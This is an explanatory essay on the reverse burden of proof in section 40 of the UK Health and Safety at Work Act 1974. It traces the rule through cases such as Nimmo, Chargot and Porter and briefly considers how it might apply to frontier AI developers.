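# The reverse burden of proof in section 40 of the UK Health and Safety at Work Act, and what it offers frontier AI regulation

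## What section 40 says and the law it belongs to

Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* (the 1974 Act) is a rule about proof in British criminal law. Employers and some others must keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", which roughly means they must take a precaution unless its cost is out of all proportion to the risk. Failing to do so is a crime, and section 40 makes the defendant prove at trial that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Lawyers call this a reverse burden because the prosecution normally has to prove everything on which guilt depends.

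Suppose a joinery firm runs a bench saw without a guard and an employee loses two fingers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces most of the 1974 Act, prosecutes. The firm argues that any guard on the market that fitted the saw would have made it useless for the work. Under the ordinary rule, the prosecutor would have to make the jury sure that a guard, or some other precaution, was reasonably practicable. Under section 40, the firm has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. If two engineers disagree in the witness box and the jurors cannot choose between them, the firm has not done so, and the jury should convict if the prosecution has proved the rest of its case.

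Section 40 of the 1974 Act is headed "Onus of proving limits of what is practicable etc.", and Parliament has not changed its wording since passing the Act. The section applies when the charge is breach of a duty to do what is practicable or reasonably practicable, or to use the best practicable means. Then "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing "more than was in fact done" was not practicable, or not reasonably practicable, depending on the duty. Where the duty was to use the best practicable means, the accused has to prove that no better means was practicable.

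The word "more" means that a defendant has to prove a negative about the precautions it left out, and evidence that it took many others is not enough by itself. Section 40 applies only to duties that carry one of those three qualifications. Section 7, for instance, requires employees to take reasonable care at work. That duty is not qualified by "practicable", so the prosecutor has to prove the employee's lack of care in the usual way.

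### How the 1974 Act fits together

In *Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974*, HSE describes the 1974 Act as the primary piece of legislation on occupational health and safety in Great Britain. Its core is a handful of general duties, two of which matter most for section 40.

Section 2 of the 1974 Act requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of its employees, so far as is reasonably practicable. The section gives a non-exhaustive list of what this duty includes: safe plant and systems of work, safe handling and storage of articles and substances, information, training and supervision, a safe place of work with safe ways in and out, and a decent working environment.

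Section 3 requires an employer to conduct its undertaking so that people it does not employ, but who may be affected, are not exposed to risks to their health or safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable. These people can include contractors, customers, neighbours and passers-by, and the section does not limit the duty to a particular industry or technology. HSE calls the section's scope very broad and has written a separate policy to guide enforcing authorities on when to use it. Parliament has narrowed the section once for the self-employed, who since October 2015 have owed the duty only if they run an undertaking of a kind that regulations prescribe.

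Sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act set duties, but the offence is in section 33(1)(a), which makes it a crime to fail to discharge a duty under sections 2 to 7. Some other offences in the same list require knowledge or intent, such as making a statement "which he knows to be false" or "intentionally" obstructing an inspector. Section 33(1)(a) has no such wording, so a prosecutor need not show that anyone at the company meant harm or knew that it was breaking the law. The prosecutor also need not prove an injury, because the duty in section 3 is about exposing people to risks, and an employer can do that for years before anyone gets hurt. The maximum penalties are in a schedule that Parliament substituted by an Act of 2008, which also made prison available for many more of these offences.

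Under section 37, if a company commits an offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager, secretary or similar officer, or because of that person's neglect, the officer is also guilty. Section 37 does not use the phrase "reasonably practicable", so the prosecution must prove the officer's consent, connivance or neglect without relying on section 40, although section 40 may have helped it prove the company's offence.

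Section 40 then sets out who must prove what on the issue that most often decides such trials. Section 17 is a similar provision for Approved Codes of Practice, the official codes on how to comply with particular duties. HSE's guide for its enforcement staff, *Proving the offence*, explains that once the prosecution proves that the accused did not follow a relevant provision of a code, the court will treat the breach of duty as proved unless the accused shows that it complied with the duty in some other way.

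Ministers have also extended section 40 well beyond the ordinary workplace. The notes to the current text of the 1974 Act list regulations that apply it, sometimes with modifications, to major accident hazards, the contained use of genetically modified organisms, biocidal products and railways. They also list the 2015 regulations for offshore oil and gas installations, which are built around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an operation is acceptably safe. The reverse burden therefore already applies in industries where accidents are rare and very large.

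### What "reasonably practicable" means

The 1974 Act does not define "reasonably practicable". Courts take its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a Court of Appeal decision in a civil case about a death in a coal mine.

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large mass of material fell from its side and killed him. The wall was very hard fireclay, with no timber or lining to support it. The fall came from a hidden defect that miners called a glassy slant, a patch of smooth, slippery material that does not bind to its surroundings. Here it was a fossilised tree. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, the mine owner had to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and could escape liability only by proving that no reasonably practicable measure would have prevented the breach.

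In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Board, the public body that ran the mines, lost because it could not show the court that it had weighed the risk against the cost. The evidence was that its officials had never considered whether it was reasonably practicable to support the roadway in question. The Board argued that the walls had been firm, with no sign of a defect, and that if this roadway needed support, so did every roadway in every mine, which would be prohibitively expensive. The court rejected that comparison because the Board had to consider the roadways that needed support, and could support some roadways without supporting all of them. More than half of the existing roads already had artificial support.

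Lord Justice Asquith described that weighing in *Edwards*, in a passage that judges still quote. He said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice that the precaution would involve, "whether in money, time or trouble". If there is a "gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice, the owner has discharged the burden. Asquith added that the owner must make this calculation before the accident.

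The gross disproportion test favours safety. Suppose a precaution would cost £12,000 and remove a risk that the parties agree to value at £10,000. A plain cost-benefit test would let the employer leave it out. Asquith's test would very probably require it, since £12,000 is hardly out of all proportion to £10,000. If the precaution cost £500,000, the employer could leave it out. Asquith gave no ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and HSE tells its staff that this is a question of fact for the court on the evidence. Judges also favour safety outside the safety statutes. Stephen Gilles, in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (2002), found that when English judges balance costs and benefits in ordinary negligence claims, they often require a precaution unless its cost is disproportionately, and not just marginally, greater than its benefit.

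The test also limits what an owner must do. In *Marshall v Gotham*, a later mining case in the Court of Appeal, the claimant's argument, in its extreme form, was that an owner must provide any support that engineering allows, short of making the mine unworkable, whatever the experts thought necessary beforehand. Lord Justice Jenkins rejected this, pointing out that it would make an owner liable when a roof fell for some unforeseeable reason, even if the best mining engineers in the country had told him it was secure. The test uses the best assessment that anyone could have made just before the accident, without hindsight, and an owner cannot rely on an assessment that nobody carried out.

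"Practicable" on its own sets a stricter standard. According to HSE, it requires a duty-holder (the person or company with the safety duty) to take any measure that is possible given current knowledge and invention, regardless of cost.

The Court of Appeal held in *R v HTM Ltd* (2006) that "so far as is reasonably practicable" qualifies the duty itself and is not a defence to a breach of it. An employer who has done everything reasonably practicable has therefore broken no duty. Section 40 thus makes the accused prove something on which guilt depends, and this brings it into tension with the presumption of innocence.

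### Burdens of proof and the presumption of innocence

English law uses "burden of proof" for two obligations. The legal burden is the duty to prove a disputed fact to the required standard, and whoever bears it loses on that point if the proof falls short. Magistrates or a jury decide whether a party has met it at the end of the trial, on all the evidence. The evidential burden is the much lighter duty to produce enough evidence to make an issue worth considering, and the judge decides during the trial whether a party has done so.

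Self-defence is an example of the lighter, evidential burden. A man on trial for assault has to point to some evidence that he was defending himself. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he was not. If section 40 worked the same way, the joinery firm would need only some credible evidence that no guard would fit, and the prosecutor would then have to make the jury sure that one would. But HSE says explicitly that the defendant bears the legal burden under section 40. In a 2001 House of Lords case that HSE cites, Lord Steyn said that transferring a legal burden has a "far more drastic" effect on the presumption of innocence than imposing an evidential one.

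The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, which judges usually explain by telling jurors that they must be sure. A defendant who bears a legal burden, as an employer does under section 40, need only meet the lower civil standard, the balance of probabilities, by showing that its case is more likely than not to be true.

The classic statement of the ordinary rule is in *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), a murder case. Reginald Woolmington, a farm worker, went to see his wife, who had left him, with a sawn-off gun under his coat. He said he had meant to frighten her into coming home by threatening to kill himself, and that the gun had gone off by accident and killed her. The first jury could not agree. At the second trial the judge told the jurors that once the Crown had proved that she died at Woolmington's hands, he had to show that the killing was an accident or something less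 than murder. They convicted him, and he was under sentence of death when his case reached the House of Lords, then the highest court in the country.

Viscount Sankey, the Lord Chancellor, traced the judge's direction back to a textbook of 1762 and found no earlier authority for it. He held that an accused man need only raise a doubt, not satisfy the jury that he is innocent, and the House quashed the conviction. Sankey called the prosecution's duty to prove guilt the "golden thread" of English criminal law, but in the same sentence he made it subject to the defence of insanity and "any statutory exception". Section 40 is a statutory exception. *Woolmington* prevents judges from creating reverse burdens but leaves Parliament free to enact them.

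Since October 2000 defendants in British courts have been able to use the Human Rights Act 1998 to challenge a reverse burden under Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives everyone charged with a criminal offence the right to be presumed innocent until proved guilty according to law. Section 3 of the Act requires judges to interpret legislation compatibly with Convention rights so far as possible. One way is reading down, which means giving a statute a narrower meaning than its words suggest. If a reverse burden goes too far, a court can read a duty to "prove" something as a duty only to raise it in evidence, which returns the legal burden to the prosecution.

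Courts have read down reverse burdens in other statutes. In *R v Keogh* (2007), which HSE cites as a contrast to section 40, the Court of Appeal held that the reverse burdens in sections 2 and 3 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 had to be read as evidential to be compatible with Article 6. The court had refused to read down section 40 in *R v Davies* (2002), and the section still imposes a legal burden.

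That survival is one reason the rule interests people who want law for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Another is that it requires the company that creates a risk to account for its precautions, including those it decided against. A developer that released a model without ever asking whether a further safeguard was worth its cost would be badly placed under such a rule, for much the same reason as the National Coal Board. But the cases that give section 40 its authority are about workplaces and their surroundings. No court has tried an AI offence modelled on section 40, and the case for creating one rests on analogy.

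## Nimmo v Alexander Cowan and the origin of the rule before 1974

Before 1974 Parliament wrote "reasonably practicable" into safety laws in different ways, and lawyers disagreed about who had to prove what was reasonably practicable. The leading case is *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons Ltd* (1967), a Scottish appeal that the House of Lords decided by three votes to two. Lord Reid, who dissented, began his speech by describing the state of the statutes.

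Some duties, Lord Reid explained, were absolute. An employer who broke one was liable even if the accident came from a hidden defect or compliance was impossible. Many other duties were qualified, and Parliament had drafted the qualification in several ways. Sometimes one section laid down an absolute duty and another made it a defence to prove that compliance was impracticable. The Coal Mines Act 1911, under which the National Coal Board lost in *Edwards*, worked in much this way. Sometimes a single section told the occupier of a factory to do something "so far as reasonably practicable", or to take all practicable steps towards some result. Other provisions fitted none of these patterns, and Reid could often find no reason for the differences.

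Where the defence was in a separate section, Reid thought it might well be enough to prove the breach and leave the employer to prove the defence. Where the qualification was in the same provision as the duty, he saw much room for doubt. The words could be an excuse for leaving a place unsafe, which the employer would have to prove. Or they could be part of the definition of the duty, in which case there was no breach unless the person alleging it proved that a safer place was reasonably practicable.

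### The fall from the pulp bales

On 18 May 1964 Alexander Nimmo was unloading bales of pulp from railway wagons in a factory. He had to stand on the bales, and when one tipped up he fell and fractured his skull and three ribs. He sued his employers under section 29(1) of the Factories Act 1961, which provided that every place where a person had to work "shall, so far as is reasonably practicable, be made and kept safe".

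Nimmo's lawyers pleaded that the bales were insecure and that his place of work was therefore unsafe, but they deliberately did not plead that the employers could reasonably have made it safe. The employers said that they could not have, and Lord Reid accepted that they had no control over the loading, which the seller of the pulp had no doubt done. They also asked the court to dismiss the claim before hearing any evidence, arguing that Nimmo had not pleaded an essential part of it. They won before a single judge in December 1965 and again on appeal in the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, in June 1966.

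Lord Reid said the point was "not a mere technicality". If the employers were right, Nimmo had to plead that a safe workplace was reasonably practicable and describe a method of achieving it, in enough detail to warn them of the evidence he would bring. If Nimmo was right, he could wait for the employers to call their witnesses and then cross-examine them, and he would need to set out a method of his own only if he wanted to call evidence about it. An injured labourer might then not have to pay an engineer to design a safer way of unloading before he knew what his employers had considered.

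Nimmo was a civil case, but Lord Reid started by asking what a prosecutor would have to prove. An injured worker could sue only if the employer had broken the statute, and breaking it was an offence. The worker had to show only that an offence was probable, a lower standard than in a prosecution. But Reid could not see how the burden of proof on any essential element of the offence could differ between civil and criminal cases. The House's decision in Nimmo would therefore affect prosecutions as well.

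### Why the judges divided

Nimmo relied on a Scottish statute of 1954 on criminal procedure, under which a prosecutor did not have to disprove any "exception, exemption, proviso, excuse, or qualification". Lord Reid tested this argument against the model charges in the statute's schedule. He found only one for an offence drafted like section 29, which applied to parents whose child had failed "without reasonable excuse" to attend school regularly. The model charge included those words, even though the statute apparently let prosecutors leave excuses out. Reid inferred that the lack of a reasonable excuse was part of the offence. By the same logic, a factory occupier committed an offence only by leaving a place less safe than was reasonably practicable. Reid and Lord Wilberforce concluded that the claimant or prosecutor had to prove that making the place safe was reasonably practicable.

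The majority, Lord Guest, Lord Upjohn and Lord Pearson, held that once the claimant or prosecutor had proved that the workplace was unsafe, the employer had to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to make it safe. They applied the old rule that whoever relies on an exception must prove that it applies. The judges do not seem to have disagreed about the rule itself, since Lord Wilberforce, in dissent, called it orthodox in both civil and criminal law. They disagreed about whether "so far as is reasonably practicable" created an exception at all.

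All five judges agreed that when a statute's wording does not settle who bears the burden of proof, the court should look at the harm Parliament was trying to cure and at practical considerations, especially how easily each side could prove the point. Under the ordinary law of negligence, an injured employee already had to plead and prove that the employer had failed to take reasonably practicable steps. Lord Guest, in the majority, could not think that Parliament meant the section "to place such a limited obligation on employers". Lord Upjohn, also in the majority, said the whole object of the Factories Act was to reinforce the employer's common law obligation. The UK Supreme Court quoted both passages in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011).

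Ease of proof also tends to favour the worker, because employers usually know more about their plant than the people it injures, a point later courts emphasised. The facts of *Nimmo* illustrate this imperfectly, since someone else had loaded the wagons, but the employers would have known whether anyone checked or secured the bales before Nimmo climbed onto them.

The majority's reading had some earlier support in *Trott v W E Smith (Erectors) Ltd* (1957), where Lord Justice Jenkins said that the same qualification in building regulations shifted the burden of proof. But one changed vote in *Nimmo* would have produced the opposite rule. The House sent the case back to Scotland without awarding Nimmo damages, and his employers could still try to prove there that they could not reasonably have done more.

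### The same question in the criminal courts

*Nimmo* was a civil claim, and the prosecution Reid discussed was hypothetical. The Court of Appeal considered an actual prosecution in *R v Edwards* (1974), which is unrelated to the mining case of that name. Errington Edwards leased premises in Railton Road, Brixton. Police counted 323 people going in over a few nights in October 1972, mostly after the pubs had closed. When officers entered with a warrant the following week, they found a basement bar and about 70 people, most of them drinking beer. The Crown Court convicted Edwards of selling alcohol without a licence, although the prosecution had called no evidence that he did not have one.

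His counsel argued on appeal that a defendant had to prove an exception only when the facts were peculiarly within his own knowledge. Counsel said these facts were not, because the clerk to the licensing justices kept a register that the Brixton police could have consulted. The court conceded that there was much to be said for this argument if the rule depended on knowledge. But it traced the phrase to a judgment of 1816 and found no case in the century and a half since that explained how a court should decide who knew what, or whether the judge or the jury should decide it.

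Lord Justice Lawton instead traced the rule to old practice about what a prosecutor had to put in a charge. By the end of the seventeenth century, lawyers distinguished exceptions, which the prosecutor had to plead and disprove, from provisos, which the accused had to raise. The distinction was hard to apply, notably under the game laws, which listed some ten qualifications that entitled a person to keep a gun. Lawton derived the rule in *Regina v Edwards* from this history. The rule covers statutes that prohibit an act "save in specified circumstances", or except by people with a specified qualification or licence. The accused has the legal burden of proving that he was entitled to do the act, and the prosecutor does not need even preliminary evidence that he was not.

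The rule in *R v Edwards* suits licences better than safety duties. Section 29 ordered occupiers to achieve something as far as they reasonably could, rather than prohibiting an act and exempting certain people. An employer could have argued that *Edwards* had no bearing on such a duty, and that *Nimmo* was a civil case on one section of one Act.

The House of Lords considered both decisions in *R v Richard Hunt* (1986), a drug possession case about who had to prove whether a statutory exception applied. Lord Griffiths held that Parliament can put a burden of proof on a defendant without saying so expressly, and that the burden is the same whether the trial is before magistrates or a jury. Lord Ackner added that the "statutory exception" in *Woolmington*, the murder case that established the prosecution's ordinary burden, includes exceptions that arise by necessary implication. He also objected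 to making the burden in such cases only evidential, because discharging an evidential burden "merely raises an issue" and proves nothing.

In *Regina v Hunt (Richard)*, Lord Griffiths approved the approach in *Nimmo* to unclear wording but made it more favourable to the accused. He regarded ease of proof as very important because Parliament "can never lightly be taken" to have imposed an onerous duty on a defendant to prove his innocence, and he said courts should be very slow to infer such a duty. If safety prosecutions had still depended on that inference in 1986, employers could have used the passage to reopen the three-to-two decision in *Nimmo*.

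### What section 40 settled

By then Parliament had dealt with the point for safety offences. The process began with a committee chaired by Lord Robens, a former head of the National Coal Board, which reported on 19 July 1972. Hansard (1972) records Maurice Macmillan, the Employment Secretary, telling the Commons that day that the committee wanted to unify the main safety statutes "within a single comprehensive framework of legislation". Bringing the duties together in one Act allowed Parliament to set one rule on the burden of proof for all of them, though the recommendation to unify them did not settle what that rule should be.

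The clearest official explanation of section 40 came on 18 February 1975, when Mr Skeet MP asked the Employment Secretary to amend it so that the prosecution bore the burden of proof in criminal cases (Hansard, 1975). Harold Walker, answering for the government, refused. He said Parliament had included the section "to put beyond doubt the burden of proof" where the offence was failing to do what was practicable or reasonably practicable. He did not mention *Nimmo*, but Lord Reid had set out the same doubt in that case eight years earlier.

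Walker's further reason was that defendants "will already have considered as part of their statutory duty what means are practicable". The court in *Edwards v National Coal Board* likewise expected the owner to have weighed the risk against the cost before the accident. This reasoning suits a company that records its decisions, but a small firm that took sensible precautions by habit, without considering the alternatives, may have done everything reasonably practicable and still find that hard to prove.

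Section 40 therefore replaced an inference from one section of the Factories Act with an express rule for every safety offence qualified by one of its three phrases. Prosecutors no longer had to argue about whether a qualification was an exception or part of the duty, and the accused could not rely on differences in drafting. Henderson Chambers' *The reverse burden of proof in health and safety prosecutions* (2021) points out that the words "for the accused to prove" do not state whether the burden is legal or only evidential. The Court of Appeal did not settle that until *Davies* in 2002. A legislature that wanted the same rule for frontier AI developers could avoid both arguments by stating that the accused bears a legal burden.

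### What happened to claims like Nimmo's

Section 40 applies only to prosecutions, so injured workers who sued under the Factories Act continued to rely on *Nimmo*. *Baker* shows how much they still had to prove. Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory from the age of 15 and lost some hearing after 18 years of noise at about 85 decibels, below the limit of 90 in the official code of the time. The Court of Appeal held that a workplace noisy enough to damage her hearing was unsafe, whatever people thought at the time, and that the employer had not justified failing to provide ear protection. It awarded her two-thirds of £5,000.

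The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision. Lord Mance accepted that the employer had to prove that greater safety was not reasonably practicable, but only after the employee had proved that the workplace was unsafe by the knowledge and standards of the time. He also thought that "reasonably practicable" calls for largely the same weighing of risk and precautions as ordinary negligence. If so, much of what the section added for workers was the shift in the burden of proof. In a remark not necessary to the decision, he said that requiring "at least a substantial disproportion" between cost and risk was an unjustified gloss on the statute. That is hard to reconcile with Asquith's "gross disproportion" in *Edwards v National Coal Board*.

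Two years later Parliament removed the right to bring most of these claims. Injured people had never been able to sue for breach of sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act, but they could generally sue for breach of the more detailed safety regulations. Under section 69 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, they can sue for breach of safety regulations only where regulations specifically provide for it. Grubb's *Civil war* records that the House of Lords voted against the change on 6 March 2013 and gave way on 22 April. The change took effect on 1 October, with some exceptions, according to Brightmine's *Changes to strict liability come into force*.

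The official notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* explain that the government was responding to a 2011 review by Professor Löfstedt, who had found it potentially unfair that some regulations made employers pay compensation even when they had done all that was reasonable to protect their staff. That criticism applies to absolute duties but not to a duty like the one in *Nimmo*, because an employer who proved that nothing more was reasonably practicable did not have to pay. Parliament removed the right to sue for breach of either kind of duty.

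An injured worker must now generally prove negligence (Oxford University Press, *Web links*). Someone who fell from a bale today would have to show what the employers should have done to prevent the fall. Nimmo's lawyers went to the House of Lords to avoid having to show this. If HSE prosecuted the same employers, it could still rely on section 40.

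## What the prosecution must prove before the burden moves

If HSE prosecuted Nimmo's employers today, section 40 would not help it until it had proved beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant owed the duty, that the duty protected the person in question, and that the defendant exposed that person to a risk to health or safety. If the jurors are unsure about any of these, they must acquit without considering what was reasonably practicable.

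Under section 2 of the 1974 Act, the prosecutor must prove that the defendant is an employer and that the person at risk is its employee. Under section 3, that person can be anyone else whom the business may affect. The solicitor Michael Veal explains in *Controlled risks* that two companies can owe duties to the same worker, and that neither can escape its duty by delegating the job. In the joinery firm's case, payroll records would prove most of this, and the prosecutor would then have to prove that the work exposed the man to the blade.

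The model charge for section 2 in HSE's *Sample informations* can mislead. It alleges that the employer failed to ensure its employees' safety "so far as was reasonably practicable", but under section 40 the prosecutor does not have to prove what was reasonably practicable.

### The death of Shaun Riley

The leading case on what the prosecution must prove is *R v Chargot Ltd*, which the House of Lords decided on 10 December 2008. Shaun Riley died on 10 January 2003 when the dumper truck he was driving up a ramp overturned and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident, and investigators never established its precise cause, but they found a badly run site. The law firm CMS, in *R v Chargot*, reports that Riley was not wearing a seat belt and that nobody had provided training or safety helmets or carried out any risk assessment.

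HSE prosecuted Riley's employer, Chargot Limited, under section 2 and the principal contractor, Ruttle Contracting Limited, under section 3. It also prosecuted George Henry Ruttle, who was a director of Chargot and, according to Horlock and Snarr's *Proving it in reverse* (2009), the managing director of the contractor. A jury at Preston Crown Court convicted all three. Chargot was fined £75,000, Ruttle Contracting £100,000 and Ruttle himself £75,000, according to the trade magazine SHP's *Lords’ ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008).

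The prosecution had argued that it needed to prove only a risk of injury arising from the state of affairs at work. The defendants' counsel, Richard Lissack QC, replied that it had to identify and prove the particular acts or omissions that broke the duty, because otherwise his clients could not answer them. Anything less, he said, was incompatible with the presumption of innocence. The defendants also argued that the jurors had to agree unanimously on which breach had occurred, according to *House of Lords ruling on the burden on the Prosecution* by 9SJS, prosecuting counsel's chambers. This could have decided the case, because there were several shortcomings and no known cause. Some jurors might have blamed the missing training and others the missing seat belt, and on the defendants' argument a jury split in that way could not convict.

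The Lords rejected both arguments. Lord Hope gave the leading speech, which the Court of Appeal quoted at length in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009). He said that sections 2 and 3 "describe a result which the employer must achieve or prevent" without prescribing the means. Once the prosecution proves that the employer did not achieve or prevent that result, it has a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to convict on if the defendant does not answer it. The burden then passes to the defendant under section 40. Lord Hope contrasted sections 4 to 6 of the 1974 Act, which list more specific measures, so a prosecutor must say which of them the defendant failed to take.

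Lord Brown agreed that a prosecutor need not prove specific failures "for all the world as if these were necessary ingredients of the offence charged". The jurors therefore did not have to agree on any particular failure. The missing training and risk assessments mattered a great deal, because they made it hard for the companies to show that they could not reasonably have done more. But the prosecution did not have to prove that any of them caused Riley's death.

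The Lords also upheld Ruttle's conviction, which required the prosecution to prove consent, connivance or neglect as well. Lord Hope set no fixed rule for proving this, but said the question was whether the officer "should have been put on inquiry" about whether safety procedures were in place. He added that the heavier penalties due the following month did not change that test. The Lords also approved the decision in *Davies* not to read down section 40.

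### When nobody has been hurt

Lord Hope said that where someone is injured at work "the facts will speak for themselves", since otherwise there would have been no accident. But sections 2 and 3 do not require an injury, and he accepted that a case without one "cannot be dealt with so easily". In such a case the prosecutor must identify the particular risk and prove "the respects in which there was a breach of duty", which takes more than asserting that a state of affairs existed.

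If an inspector found the joinery firm's saw unguarded before anyone was injured, the prosecutor could still prove the offence with evidence of where the blade was, who used the saw and how close their hands came to it. Proving this is easy enough for a saw but would be harder for an AI model that had not yet harmed anyone. An offence copied from sections 2 and 3 would still require the prosecutor to do so.

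Lord Hope's remark about breaches of duty in these cases is hard to reconcile with his main holding, since he had just said that the prosecution need not prove particular failings. The most likely explanation is that when there has been no accident, a prosecutor can rarely show the risk without describing what was wrong. On that reading, the failings are evidence of the risk but not ingredients of the offence.

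### What counts as a risk

The main limit on what counts as a risk is that it must be real. If every accident proved a risk, and every conceivable danger counted as one, the prosecution would have very little to prove. The clearest example of this limit is *R v Porter*, which the Court of Appeal decided in May 2008, a few months before the Lords' ruling in *Chargot*.

James Porter was headmaster of a private school in North Wales. In July 2004, according to Personnel Today, 59 children were in the school playground, which had two levels joined by brick steps, and the one teacher on duty left for about 30 seconds. A boy of three and three-quarters jumped from the fourth step, a drop of 22.5 inches, and landed on his face. Doctors would have expected a full recovery, but he caught MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection, in hospital and died of it. The jury convicted Porter under section 3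 by eleven to one.

The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because there was no evidence that the school had exposed the boy to a real risk. Lord Justice Moses, quoted in *Regina v Porter*, said that no single test separates real risks from hypothetical ones, but juries must consider certain factors. The absence of earlier accidents "in circumstances which occur day after day" was highly relevant. Children had used those steps countless times, nobody suggested that the steps were badly built, and there were plenty of other places to jump from. The court regarded a fall of this kind as part of everyday life. Since the prosecution had not proved a risk, Porter did not have to prove anything about extra supervision.

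Moses's point about past accidents depends on the activity being repeated often. A clean record is good evidence that steps children use every day are safe, but much weaker evidence that an operation is safe if it is new or could go wrong only rarely.

In *Chargot*, Lord Hope called *Porter* exceptional but used it to explain what "risk" means. He said the 1974 Act does not aim to create an environment free of all risk and is not directed at risks that are "trivial or fanciful". He described a material risk as one "which any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against". Defendants could read this description as adding something for the prosecution to prove, and the trial judge in *EGS* read it that way.

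The *EGS* case arose from the death in April 2006 of a nine-year-old boy who was visiting his grandparents' flats. He leaned through a 160 mm gap between a heavy electric gate and its pillar and pressed a button on the inside that opened the gate. As the gate opened, the gap narrowed to about 110 mm and crushed him. The company that had installed the electrical components pointed out that putting the button there was common practice. Its director had seen the gap but not recognised it as a hazard. The judge at Bournemouth Crown Court stopped the case against the company on this charge, ruling that the risk was not foreseeable.

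The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. The prosecution had to prove that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful, and that was a question for the jury. It did not have to prove that a reasonable company would have noticed the risk, or that the installer had caused the death. The judges said that a risk is a danger that exists now, whether or not anyone recognises it. They thought Lord Hope's "reasonable person" was only a helpful way of asking whether a risk was trivial.

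### Where foreseeability comes in

The judges in *EGS* continued to treat foreseeability as part of the defendant's case, as the Court of Appeal had in *R v HTM Ltd* (2006). Two of HTM's workers died when equipment they were moving touched an overhead power cable. The company wanted to tell the jury that it had trained and instructed the men, that their own actions had led to the accident, and that it could not have foreseen those actions. HSE argued that this evidence was irrelevant and that a 1999 regulation barred employers from using an employee's default as a defence.

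HSE lost on both points. The likelihood of an accident is part of the weighing that *Edwards v National Coal Board* requires, so a jury deciding what was reasonably practicable has to hear about it. The regulation concerned defences, so it did not apply once the court had ruled that reasonable practicability is not a defence. According to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act*, the House of Lords declined to hear HSE's further appeal in August 2006, but HTM would still have to persuade a jury on the facts.

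The joint appeals of Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia, decided by the Court of Appeal in August 2011, slightly changed what the prosecution must prove and remain the leading guidance on risk. A Tangerine employee died while trying to unblock a sweet-making machine at the company's factory in Poole. In the Veolia case, an agency worker was picking litter on foot beside a dual carriageway while a colleague followed in a van. The van pulled partly into the road to pass a post, and a lorry hit it from behind, throwing it forward and killing the agency worker. Tangerine was fined £300,000 and Veolia £225,000.

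*Sweet tangerine* (McManus and Balysz, 2011) sets out the defence arguments. Tangerine argued that the risk was of an employee inexplicably entering a machine he had not isolated, against his instructions, and that no employer could have foreseen this. Veolia argued that the risk came from a stranger's bad driving, not from its own business. Both companies described the risk by retelling the accident, and almost any accident looks unlikely when described in enough detail.

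Lord Justice Hughes described the risks more generally, as being trapped in the machine's moving parts and being hit by a vehicle while working beside the road. He said sections 2 and 3 "command an enquiry into the possibility of injury", not into how likely the actual events were, and require employers "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". The cause of the accident is not an element of the offence, though a judge may consider it when passing sentence. An accident is only evidence of a risk, so it does not always prove an offence.

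Hughes accepted that foreseeability has some bearing on whether a material risk exists, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Baker* four months earlier. McManus and Balysz thought this softened the law in defendants' favour but doubted that it would change many results. Veal, who acted in the appeals, agreed that employers need do nothing about wholly unforeseeable risks, but asked how many such risks there really are.

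The change could matter more for hazards that experts dispute. The prosecution must prove that the risk was real, so the defendant gets the benefit of the doubt if jurors are unsure whether the danger was more than fanciful. If they are sure the risk was real but cannot decide how likely the danger looked at the time, their uncertainty counts against the defendant. A prosecutor who charged an AI developer with creating a risk that respected scientists called imaginary might lose before section 40 applied.

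### The complaint about fair notice

Defence lawyers, including Lissack in the Lords, object that after *Chargot* a company can go to trial without knowing what it should have done differently. Section 40 strengthens the objection, because the defendant must prove that it could not reasonably have done "more" when it may not know which precautions the prosecutor has in mind. Sarah Murray, a solicitor whom SHP quoted after the ruling, said that because courts judge employers' actions with hindsight "the odds are therefore stacked against the business". Albion Chambers' *Regulatory Newsletter December 2010* (2010) describes uncertainty at an earlier stage, when barristers have difficulty advising clients who do not yet know what charges they may face.

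The Lords said that the prosecution must give fair notice of its case. They quoted a 2000 Scottish decision about a farmer's bull that had attacked a man working on a roadside verge. That decision required the charge to specify "the particular operation said to give rise to the risk" (2 Hare Court, 2022). In *Chargot* the charge met that requirement by referring to the driving or use of dumper trucks. HSE's *Drafting informations* tells inspectors to state the risk and, under section 3, the part of the defendant's business that created it. They may put further detail in a separate case summary.

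This is only a partial answer. Ruttle's companies knew they had to defend the use of dumper trucks, but they could not tell from the charge whether the trial would focus on seat belts, training or the ramp. A case summary can supply this detail, though HSE's guidance says only that inspectors may include it.

Prosecutors often allege specific failings anyway, because they make the case more persuasive. The prosecution in *EGS* cited many regulations, European and British standards, and codes of practice. The Court of Appeal suspected that these had distracted the trial judge, and it decided the point without them. A child could reach the button from outside the gate, and that alone was enough to require an answer from the company.

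## How defendants prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable

A company defending a case like *EGS* needs evidence about the precautions it took, the ones it left out, and why it left them out. Much of this evidence is already in its files when the accident happens, and the same files can help the prosecutor.

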